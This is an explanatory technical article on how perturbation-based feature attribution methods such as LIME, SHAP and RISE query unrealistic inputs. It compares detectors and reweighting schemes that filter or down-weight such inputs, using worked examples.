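# Filtering and reweighting unrealistic perturbations in feature attribution

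## How attribution methods come to query unrealistic inputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and the average applicant's at 10%, an attribution splits the 20-point difference among income, age, existing debts and the model's other inputs. The features are words for a text classifier and pixels or patches for an image classifier, where the scores usually appear as a heat map over the image. Developers use the scores to check that a model relies on the features they intended, and people affected by a decision can use them to dispute it.

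Attribution scores are easy to compute for a linear model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts from $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, where $\beta_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. This term is the change in output from an input in which the feature equals zero, and zero can be an arbitrary value. In one of the paper's examples, recoding sex so that male is 1 rather than 0 changes the attribution for the same man from 0 to −10 without changing the predictions.

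Neural networks and large tree ensembles have no coefficients to read off like this, so attribution methods usually treat the model as a black box, changing its input and observing how the output changes.

### Perturb, query, aggregate

The experiment has three steps. First, the method makes perturbed inputs, which are copies of the explained input with some features masked or replaced. It then queries the model by running it on every copy and recording the output. Finally, it aggregates the outputs into one score per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 published methods into a scheme of this kind. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks (such as the predicted probability or the loss), and how it summarises the results. Many of these methods need no access to the model's weights or gradients,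 which is a large part of their appeal.

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score for a location is the original class score minus the score with that location covered. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face and left a ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The map depends on the size of the square. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares widths from 10 to 90 pixels, of which 35 was chosen as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

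Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the single moving square with a large set of random masks. For each mask, RISE switches every cell of a coarse grid on with probability $p$ and off otherwise, enlarges the grid to image size with smooth interpolation, shifts it by a random offset and multiplies the image by it, so that the switched-off regions fade to black. The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is then the average model output over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

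$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{\sum_{i} M_i(\lambda)\,f(M_i\odot I)}{N\,\bar m}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\bar m$ is the average mask value. The grid is coarse partly to avoid adversarial effects, in which slight changes in pixel values cause large changes in the output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can have such effects.

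LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the outputs of the large one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe each perturbed input $z$ by a binary vector $z'$, with a 1 for every feature that keeps its original value. For images the features are patches of similar pixels, and a 0 turns the patch grey. LIME then looks for the weights $w$ of a linear model $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ that minimise

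$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

and those weights are the attributions. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the explained input grows, so nearby samples count for more. It is easy to take this for a safeguard against strange inputs, but closeness and realism are different things. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, compute the distance in the standard implementation from the binary vectors alone. The weight therefore depends only on how many features LIME replaced. A perturbed input with a single absurd replacement still gets nearly full weight.

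Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. For attribution, the players are the features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features held at their original values while the method replaces the others, and a value function $v$ gives each coalition a number, usually an average model output. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

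$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracketed term is the change in value when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction weights the coalitions so that the sum equals the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as in the bank example. Since there are $2^d$ coalitions, exact calculation for an arbitrary model becomes impractical as $d$ grows, so general-purpose software approximates the sum.

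The formula leaves open what $v$ does about the missing features, and a model that expects $d$ numbers cannot run on fewer. The marginal Shapley value draws the replacements without regard to the features held fixed:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional Shapley value draws them from their distribution given the features held fixed:

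$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In both, $x_S$ stands for the original values of the features in $S$ and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random values of the rest. The marginal version is easy to estimate by taking rows from the data, overwriting the features in $S$ with $x_S$, and averaging the outputs. The conditional version needs rows that already match on $S$, and these soon become scarce. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which might leave only the person whose prediction is being explained. They also recount that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP method in 2017, first defined their value function conditionally and then suggested the marginal one because the conditional expectation was hard to compute.

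### Where the realism goes

Drawing replacement values without regard to the rest of the input does no harm when the features are independent, but real features seldom are. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat an older warning that shuffling the columns of a dataset can produce retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. They plot the effect for two features with a correlation of 0.95. The original points lie close to the diagonal of a square, and freely shuffling one feature moves many of them far from any original point. Their paper is mostly about importance scores for a whole dataset, but they say SHAP has the same defect because it fills in missing features by the same kind of averaging.

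The same problem arises with images and text. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten digit in which a coalition of pixels stays fixed while the others come from random digits, and the resulting images are highly unrealistic as handwriting. A mask can also add evidence that wasn't in the original image. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier might label an oval region of a photograph a balloon when it is pasted on a blank canvas.

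Such inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data the model was trained on, so nobody has checked the model's output on them. Training reduces error on the training data, and test error is an average over held-out data from the same source. Changing the model's output at a point where the data never fall changes neither error, so neither can be used to judge whether the output there is sensible. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the true function everywhere on the data, with zero training and test error, and still have drastically different Shapley values from those of the true function.

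*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that a model's output on inputs unlike its training data depends largely on the random seed, the regularisation settings and whatever leanings the architecture has before training. The paper's example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, an attribution method replaces the word with the special mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask token never occurred in that training data, so the model cannot have learned from the task what to output for it, yet every explanation depends on that output. Models can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a digit classifier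 can assign 91% confidence to an image of pure random noise.

It is harder to tell how much this matters in practice, because masking both removes information and makes the input unrealistic, and either could lower the model's score. An experiment by Hase and colleagues partly separates the two effects. They trained some text classifiers in the ordinary way and others on batches that also contained copies with most of the words removed, then masked random words in test examples for both. The second group kept up to 22.9 percentage points more accuracy on the masked inputs, though its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 0.7 points lower on average. Masking removed the same information for both groups, so much of the ordinary models' loss seems to come from unfamiliarity with masked inputs. Some of the second group's gain may also come from making better use of the remaining words.

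Frye and colleagues tested the attributions themselves on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden binary variable, except that in 1% of points the first five features read its opposite. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five deviant features the largest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so in about a quarter of cases when the noise was minimal and in about two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional values failed far less often. The forest's outputs on the perturbed inputs showed why. Splicing rows together breaks the correlations among the features and so creates outliers. The forest was arguably right to flag these spliced rows, and the error arose because the calculation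 treated them as a neutral background.

### Two features that nearly always match

For a smaller example, suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, almost always agree, with $P(0,0)=P(1,1)=0.49$ and $P(0,1)=P(1,0)=0.01$. Model A returns $x_1$ and model B returns $x_2$, so they give the same output on 98% of the data. On average, a test set of 100 rows would contain two on which they differ, but about 13% of such test sets would contain none.

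Both models return 1 for the input we want to explain, $(1,1)$. Each model's average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. The marginal value function has four values for each model.

| Features held fixed | Inputs the model runs on | $v$ for A | $v$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four, at their frequencies in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | (1,1) half the time, (1,0) half the time | 1 | 0.5 |
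| $x_2$ | (1,1) half the time, (0,1) half the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With two features the Shapley formula reduces to a plain average of two contributions: what a feature adds when it joins first, and what it adds when the other is already in place. For model A:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

For model B:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5$$

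So the attributions are $(0.5,\,0)$ for A and $(0,\,0.5)$ for B. They swap completely, for two models that the data barely distinguish.

The arithmetic also shows where the swap comes from. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other leaves $\phi_1-\phi_2=v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$, and writing out the two averages gives

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,1)\bigr)$$

The outputs at the common inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ drop out, so which feature ranks higher, and by how much, depends entirely on the model's outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which together make up 2% of the data. When $x_1$ is fixed at 1, the marginal calculation runs the model on $(1,0)$ half the time. Only 2% of real cases with $x_1=1$ have $x_2=0$, so the calculation overstates their share by a factor of 25.

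Conditional draws keep combinations of features in their real proportions. Holding $x_2=1$ gives $x_1=1$ with probability $0.49/0.50=0.98$, so for model A $v(\{2\})$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the attributions become $(0.26,\,0.24)$. For B they are $(0.24,\,0.26)$. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, since A computes only $x_1$ and $(0.5,\,0)$ is a fair description of its formula. The example is also less extreme than most real cases, because its odd inputs do sometimes occur. About 200 of them would appear in 10,000 training rows, whereas no training set of digits would include an image spliced from several digits.

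The same thing happens with trained networks. Frye and colleagues trained one on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. An auditor using marginal values to check for discrimination would have cleared the new network, even though nearly all its predictions were unchanged.

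Training on masked inputs, as Hase and colleagues recommend, brings the queries into the training distribution, but it produces a different model from the one that may already be in use. Estimating the conditional distribution well enough to sample from it is hard for the reasons given above. Three other methods keep the existing model and the easily generated perturbations, and change only how much each sample counts. The first discards unrealistic samples before averaging, using a detector, which is a model or rule that judges whether an input is OOD. Taufiq and colleagues build a value function on this idea. The second down-weights unrealistic samples. Qiu and colleagues do this by multiplying the model's output on each perturbed input by an inlier score that runs from 0 for unrealistic to 1 for realistic. The third is importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of its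 density under a realistic distribution to its density under the distribution that produced it.

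## Scoring how realistic a perturbed input is

To discard or downweight unrealistic perturbed inputs, one needs a score that is high when an input could plausibly have come from the data. Research on anomaly detection offers many such scores, but mostly for other tasks, such as detecting photographs from a different collection. Unrealistic perturbed inputs are harder to detect because part of each one is copied exactly from a real input. But an attribution method can generate any number of them, so a detector can be trained on examples.

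### Classifiers that separate real rows from perturbed ones

The simplest way to use those samples is to train a classifier on them. One copies the real rows, replaces randomly chosen features in each copy, labels the originals 1 and the altered copies 0, and fits any standard classifier to both. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new row is real. Taufiq and colleagues trained such classifiers for two tabular datasets: COMPAS, which holds criminal-history and demographic records for 6,172 defendants in Florida, and Communities and Crime, which describes US communities by 128 features.

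The labels record where a row came from, which is not quite the same as whether it is realistic. Take the two binary features that nearly always match, and suppose each copy overwrites one of them with a random value from its column. The copies then land on each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of them are perfectly ordinary rows with the label 0. With $r$ copies for every real row, the best possible classifier outputs

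$$c(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+r\,q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ among real rows and $q(x)$ its frequency among copies. For $r=1$ this gives $0.49/0.74\approx0.66$ at $(1,1)$ and $0.01/0.26\approx0.04$ at $(1,0)$. The order is right, but one of the two most typical rows in the data gets only 0.66. With ten copies per real row, which is an easy ratio to end up with because copies cost almost nothing, it gets 0.16. A cut-off at the customary 0.5 would then reject every row, including the explained input. Reading the cut-off from the classifier's outputs on held-out real rows avoids this. Solving the formula for $p/q$ also turns the output into a density ratio, which is what importance sampling needs.

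In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested such classifiers on the perturbed rows that LIME and SHAP generate. They used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and perturbed rows. It was 0.99 for LIME's rows on all three datasets. For SHAP's rows it was 0.71 on German credit records, 0.82 on COMPAS and 0.85 on Communities and Crime. They explain that SHAP's rows are harder to distinguish from the real data because they lie closer to it.

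The two-feature example suggests that some of this error is unavoidable. The best classifier correctly labels 98% of the real rows but only the mismatched half of the copies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. A balanced accuracy in the 0.70s can therefore come from a poor classifier or from perturbations that are often realistic, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

Mistakes on real rows are more worrying, and the same experiments give a lower bound on their rate. As part of a simulated attack, Carmichael and Scheirer built the forests into models that apply one decision rule to inputs the forest classifies as real and another to the rest. With the forest for SHAP, 17% of real German credit rows received a different decision from the one the rule for real inputs gives, so the forest must have classified at least 17% of them as perturbed. The lower bound is 7 to 9% for COMPAS and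 1 to 3% for Communities and Crime. With the forests for LIME, it never exceeds 1%.

### Density estimates and their cut-offs

A density estimate needs no perturbed rows at all. It gives every point an estimated density, and the detector accepts the points above a cut-off. Taufiq and colleagues set the cut-off in two ways. One is a minimum density $\epsilon$, which leaves the set

$$\mathcal{D}_\epsilon=\{x: p(x)>\epsilon\}.$$

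The other fixes a share $\alpha$ of the data and looks for the highest density cut-off at which the set still holds that share:

$$\epsilon^{(\alpha)}=\sup\{\epsilon\ge 0:\ \mathbb{P}(X\in\mathcal{D}_\epsilon)\ge\alpha\}.$$

They prove that no other set holding as much of the data has a smaller volume.

A share $\alpha$ of the data to keep is much easier to choose than a density cut-off $\epsilon$. A share of 99% means the same thing in every dataset, but typical densities vary so widely that a sensible $\epsilon$ for one dataset can be useless for another. In practice, one computes the estimated density of each row in a held-out set and puts the cut-off at the $1-\alpha$ quantile. With $\alpha=0.99$, one real row in a hundred falls below the cut-off, so the detector flags some cases that are real but rare, and the choice of $\alpha$ determines which. In the two-feature example, keeping 98%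 of the data leaves only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, while keeping 99% lets mismatched rows back in.

Estimating the density is the hard part. Kernel density estimation adds up small bumps, one placed on each training row. With enough data it recovers any well-behaved density, but its mean squared error shrinks only at the rate $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ rows and $d$ features. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many rows with two features, and $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many with the 52 features of COMPAS. Evaluation is also slow, because the density at each new point includes a contribution from every training row. Taufiq and colleagues mention an algorithm called tKDC that speeds this up by allowing errors for points whose density is close to the cut-off.

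For data with many features, they suggest a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a row into a few hidden variables and the other reconstructs the row from them. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of the density under the model. If $\exp(\mathrm{ELBO})$ is above the cut-off, the density is too. The approximation therefore errs towards rejecting good rows, provided the VAE fits the data well. This guarantee is weaker if the cut-off is itself a quantile of ELBO values, because a bound that is too low on every row also lowers the cut-off.

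Even an accurate density can conflict with common sense about what is realistic. For example, a method that replaces a missing feature with its average queries the model at $(1,\,0.5)$, a row that cannot exist because both features are binary. A kernel estimate with Gaussian bumps of width 0.5 gives, up to a constant factor, 0.50 at $(1,1)$, 0.34 at $(1,\,0.5)$ and 0.14 at $(1,0)$. The impossible row gets more than twice the density of $(1,0)$, which makes up 1% of the data, because it lies between two real rows and the bumps at both contribute to its density. The ranking of these two rows depends on the width, and reverses at 0.15.

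The effect grows with the number of features. In a Gaussian distribution, the point where every feature equals its mean has the highest density, and its log density exceeds the average log density of a sample by $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 50 features, this point is about 70 billion times as dense as a typical row. An all-average input would therefore pass any density cut-off that lets some real rows through, although nothing in the data looks like it.

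Real data are not Gaussian, but some evidence points to the same thing in practice. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared masked time series with the originals on four synthetic datasets. They kept the segments an explanation had selected and filled the rest with zeros, averages, or values drawn from the dataset. For each filling, they computed a kernel log density, where higher means more realistic, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples, where lower means more realistic.

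| Dataset | Log density, zeros | Log density, values from the data | MMD, zeros | MMD, values from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | −37 | −54 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| SeqComb-UV | −90 | −100 | 0.167 | 0.009 |
| SeqComb-MV | −257 | −260 | 0.248 | 0.026 |
| LowVar | −432 | −474 | 0.105 | 0.104 |

The estimated log density is higher for zeros than for values from the data on every dataset, and higher still for averages. On MMD, values from the data score much better than zeros on the first three datasets, and the two fillings score almost the same on LowVar.

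MMD compares whole sets, so it can't score a single perturbed input. A collection of patchwork series can resemble the data in aggregate even though each series contains jumps that no real one has. MMD's disagreement with the density estimate therefore doesn't show that the density estimate is wrong. But a flat stretch of zeros isn't obviously more natural than a jump, either. A filter based on a density estimate will probably let bland inputs through more readily than busy ones.

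### Closeness to a class centre

For photographs Qiu and colleagues avoid pixel densities and measure realism in the feature space of a neural network. Their detector adapts Generalized ODIN (G-ODIN), an existing OOD detector that trains on ordinary labelled images without any OOD examples. They train a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, whose raw score for class $i$ is the quotient $h_i(I)/g(I)$. The numerator is a cosine similarity:

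$$h_i(I)=\frac{\omega_i^{\top}f^p(I)}{\lVert\omega_i\rVert\,\lVert f^p(I)\rVert}$$

Here $f^p(I)$ is the feature vector of image $I$ in the network's penultimate layer, and $\omega_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$, which serves as the centre of that class. The denominator $g(I)$ is a scale that the network learns to compute for each image. It helps during training but is not part of the final score.

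What remains is $H(I)=\max_i h_i(I)$, the similarity to the nearest class centre. Qiu and colleagues rescale it separately for every explained image. With $P$ for a perturbed copy, $I$ for the original and $G$ for the image with all pixels greyed out, the inlier score is

$$s(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H(P)\ge H(I)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } H(P)\le H(G)\\[2pt] \dfrac{H(P)-H(G)}{H(I)-H(G)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

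Suppose the similarity is 0.80 for the original and 0.20 for plain grey. A masked copy with a similarity of 0.65 then scores $0.45/0.60=0.75$.

Qiu and colleagues use $s(P)$ as a stand-in for the probability that the image belongs to the data distribution, but the formula gives little reason to treat it as a probability. The original scores 1 even if it is unlike anything in the training set. For an image that the network barely recognises, with a similarity of, say, 0.30 for the original and 0.25 for grey, a change of 0.01 in similarity moves the score by 0.2. If grey lies closer to some class centre than the original does, a copy whose similarity falls between the two meets the conditions for both 1 and 0.

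Training the detector on four GPUs took about 68 minutes for Pascal VOC (4,510 training images in 20 classes) and 144 hours for ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). Six days is long for a step that only supports the explanation, but training is needed only once per dataset. Scoring a perturbed image then requires extracting its features with the detector's network and comparing them with the class centres. This network is separate from the classifiers that the paper explains, a ResNet-50 and a VGG16, so a masked image that is in-distribution for the detector might still be out-of-distribution for the explained model.

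The formula assumes that an all-grey image is the least realistic. That is a natural choice for the bottom of the scale, since masking every pixel produces such an image, but the case for it is mixed. Under a Gaussian density, an all-grey image would be the most probable one, because every pixel is at its average. A photo of a wall or fog can also be plain grey, whereas a camera would not produce a dog with a dozen grey squares across it. If half-masked images are more unusual inputs for the network than plain grey ones, the formula gives them all 0 and cannot distinguish among them. If masking used blurring or noise instead of grey, the bottom of the scale would also have to change.

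A more basic problem is that the cosine may not measure realism. Training pulls the features of a dog photograph towards the centre of the dog class, but it doesn't reward the network for recognising that an image looks natural. A cut-out dog on a grey field may therefore keep a high similarity, while a real photograph of the same park without the dog may get a low one, unless it contains something else from one of the classes. Because the score takes the maximum over all classes, the ball in Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian picture could keep it high even with the dog's face covered.

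Qiu and colleagues describe a case that fits this reading. For some images, the explained model's output hardly changes whichever region RISE masks, typically because the object fills the frame. Multiplying this nearly constant output by the inlier score gives a map shaped almost entirely by the inlier score, and they judge those maps to be reasonable explanations. If the score measured only realism, it would be surprising for the maps to highlight the object.

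Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well closeness to a class centre does the usual job of an OOD detector, in this case telling ImageNet photographs from images in another collection, OpenImage-O. They used averages of training features as centres, whereas Qiu and colleagues use the last layer's weights. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, was 90 to 91%, compared with 85% for the classifier's plain confidence. But to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the detector also had to reject 35 to 39% of the ImageNet photographs. Rescaling the cosines into inlier scores doesn't help with this. For copies of one image, the formula preserves the order of the cosines apart from ties at 0 and 1, so any copies that the cosine ranks wrongly stay in the wrong order or become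 tied.

### Checking the output instead of the input

Carmichael and Scheirer's k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector (KNN-CAD) scores whether the model's output is unusual for the input, rather than whether the input itself is unusual. They designed it for an auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently on perturbed inputs and who can see the model's decisions but not its probabilities.

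The auditor starts with a reference set of real rows, runs the model on them and stores the labels it returns. To score a new row $x$, KNN-CAD runs the model on $x$ and finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference set. It sorts them into those with the same label as $x$ and those with the other label, and summarises the distances in each group by their median, mean or maximum. Writing $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ for the two results, the score is

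$$s(x)=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

An empty group counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 if all the neighbours share the label of $x$ and 0 if none do. A row counts as an anomaly if it scores below a cut-off, which is a low percentile of the reference rows' scores. If the model's outputs are numerical, one first sorts them into bins.

Fitting takes little compute because there is no network to train, and nearly all of the compute goes to running the model on the reference set. In a test on COMPAS, the scores were hardly worse when Carmichael and Scheirer used only 10% of the available reference data. They chose nearest neighbours partly because deep-learning detectors need a lot of data and most conditional detectors work poorly with categorical features, which are common in credit and court records.

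KNN-CAD can give an unrealistic input the same score as a real one. Suppose the reference set is the 98 matching rows from a typical sample of 100, and all of them count as neighbours. For model A, which returns $x_1$, the row $(1,1)$ scores 1. The mismatched row $(1,0)$ scores only 0.5, because it lies at distance 1 from both $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, whose labels differ. But for a model that returns 1 everywhere, $(1,0)$ scores 1, as would any invented row. An auditor may accept this, since an output that matches those of nearby rows does little harm, but the score can't serve as a general measure of realism.

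The opposite error seems worse for attribution. Suppose a third feature always matches the other two, so that the reference rows are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Changing only $x_2$ in $(1,1,1)$ gives $(1,0,1)$, and model A still returns 1. The reference rows with that label are at distance 1 and the others at $\sqrt2$, so the score is $\sqrt2/(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.59$. Changing only $x_1$ gives $(0,1,1)$, and the output switches to 0. The rows with the same label are now at distance $\sqrt2$ and the others at 1, so the score falls to $1/(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.41$. The two perturbed rows are equally unrealistic, but a cut-off at 0.5 would keep the first and remove the second, which is the one that reveals the influence of $x_1$.

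In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, models with no hidden second rule still got low scores on unrealistic inputs, although every score should ideally have been 1. On German credit records, the mean squared shortfall, averaged equally over real and perturbed rows, was 0.22 with LIME's rows and 0.14 with SHAP's. On COMPAS, it was 0.07 with LIME's and 0.01 with SHAP's. They attribute the difference to LIME's rows lying further from the data. KNN-CAD therefore responds to unrealistic inputs to some extent, but only through the model's outputs.

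### Perturbations that the detector has never seen

A classifier trained to separate real rows from one kind of perturbed row may be useless for another kind. Suppose it was trained on copies of the two binary features with swapped values and is then given the mean-filled row $(1,\,0.5)$. If the classifier is a decision tree that splits $x_2$ at 0.5, its rule for ties alone determines which branch the row takes. Qiu and colleagues note that settings tuned on one set of OOD inputs may not suit another, and that the space of such inputs is too large to cover with examples. The problem is more manageable for attribution, because the analyst knows in advance how the method perturbs its inputs and can train on exactly those perturbations. However, the analyst needs a new detector each time the fill value, the patch size or the usual number of replaced features changes.

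Density estimates and class-centre scores can be fitted without choosing perturbations, but people still tune them, and the tuning may not carry over to other datasets. Wang and Xiao tried to improve a related score by moving each image's features towards the nearest class region before scoring. The version they selected on ImageNet raised the AUROC on held-out images from 71.8% to 72.9%. When they applied the same rule to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the AUROC fell in all nine runs. The rule had raised the scores of unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. AUROC depends only on how familiar images rank against unfamiliar ones, and the rule put more pairs in the wrong order than it corrected.

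Much less evidence is available for masked photographs. OpenOOD, the benchmark suite in Wang and Xiao's experiments, pairs one image collection with others, so a detector can do well by detecting unfamiliar subjects or styles. A half-masked photograph of a dog has neither, since everything still visible comes from an ordinary dog photograph. An AUROC of 91% on whole images is therefore not a reliable estimate of performance on masked ones. Zheng and colleagues did measure masked inputs, but they compared ways of filling gaps in time series and didn't test whether a detector classifies individual inputs correctly.

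A proper test would need masked images with independent labels for how realistic they are, and it's not clear who could provide those labels. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true distribution, but Frye and colleagues tested their isolation forest on only one kind of outlier.

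## Discarding unrealistic samples

The simplest way to use a detector is to throw away the perturbed inputs it judges unrealistic and average the model's output over the rest. Taufiq and colleagues do this for Shapley values, and call their value function ManifoldShap. The analyst first chooses a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs that count as realistic. The value of a coalition is then the average model output over the perturbed inputs that fall inside $\mathcal{Z}$:

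$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_S}\bigl[f(X)\mid X\in\mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

Here $p_S$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs when the features in $S$ keep their original values. Taufiq and colleagues define it causally, as the distribution that results from intervening to set those features. The examples below assume that setting one of the model's inputs does not change the others, which makes $p_S$ the same as in the marginal Shapley value. A causal graph in which, say, education affects income would give a different $p_S$, but the rest of the method would stay the same.

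The definition requires the explained input to lie in $\mathcal{Z}$ and every coalition to have a nonzero probability of producing an input in $\mathcal{Z}$. The first condition leaves real rows below the cut-off without an explanation, and unusual cases are often the ones people want explained.

### From the definition to an estimate

To restrict $p_S$ to $\mathcal{Z}$, we set its density to zero outside the region and divide by the probability inside, so that the total is 1 again:

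$$p_{S,\mathcal Z}(y)=\frac{p_S(y)\,\mathbb{1}(y\in\mathcal Z)}{\mathbb{P}_{p_S}(X\in\mathcal Z)}$$

Multiplying by $f(y)$ and integrating gives the average output. The denominator is a constant, so it comes out of the integral, and it equals the mean of the indicator, which is 1 inside $\mathcal{Z}$ and 0 outside. The value function is therefore a ratio of two averages:

$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_S}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X\in\mathcal Z)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_S}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(X\in\mathcal Z)\bigr]}$$

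Both averages run over the perturbed inputs that a marginal method generates anyway. There is no need to sample from a conditional distribution.

In practice a detector $\hat g$ takes the place of the indicator. With $n$ perturbed inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for a coalition, the estimate is

$$\hat v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\frac{\sum_k \hat g(z_k)\,f(z_k)}{\sum_k \hat g(z_k)}.$$

If the detector returns only 0 or 1, the formula gives the plain mean of the model's outputs on the retained samples. If it returns a probability and the analyst applies no cut-off, the formula gives a weighted mean, so doubtful inputs still have some influence.

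### The two matched features after filtering

In the example with two binary features that nearly always match, let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The explained input is again $(1,1)$. Model A returns $x_1$ and Model B returns $x_2$, so they agree on every sample the filter keeps, and one column of values is enough for both models.

| Features held fixed | Perturbed inputs | Survivors | Acceptance rate | $v$ for A and B |
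|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four, at their frequencies in the data | (0,0), (1,1) | 98% | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | (1,1) half the time, (1,0) half the time | (1,1) | 50% | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (1,1) half the time, (0,1) half the time | (1,1) | 50% | 1 |
| both | (1,1) | (1,1) | 100% | 1 |

The acceptance rate is the share of perturbed inputs that survive the filter. The attributions are

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

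for both models. Before filtering, they were $(0.5,\,0)$ for A and $(0,\,0.5)$ for B. The outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which caused that difference, no longer have any effect. But half of the credit for A's prediction now goes to a feature that A ignores.

When features depend strongly on one another, we should expect them to receive equal shares of the attribution. Suppose there are $d$ features, and fixing any one of them leaves the explained input as the only sample that isn't discarded. Every coalition except the empty one then has the value $f(x)$, so only the first feature to join changes the value. Each feature comes first in $1/d$ of the orders, so it receives $1/d$ of the total regardless of what the model computes.

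A detector that returns probabilities reduces this effect. The best classifier trained on one altered copy per real row assigns the matching rows a probability of about 0.66 of being real, and the mismatched rows 0.04. With these probabilities as $\hat g$, A's value when only $x_2$ is fixed rises from 0.5 to $0.66/0.70\approx0.94$, and the attributions for A become $(0.28,\,0.22)$.

### Drawing until an input passes

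The ratio estimate fixes the number of draws and leaves the number of survivors to chance. Taufiq and colleagues also describe a rejection-sampling version that fixes the number of survivors. To score feature $i$, it puts the features in random order and takes $S$ to be the features that come before $i$. It then proceeds as follows:

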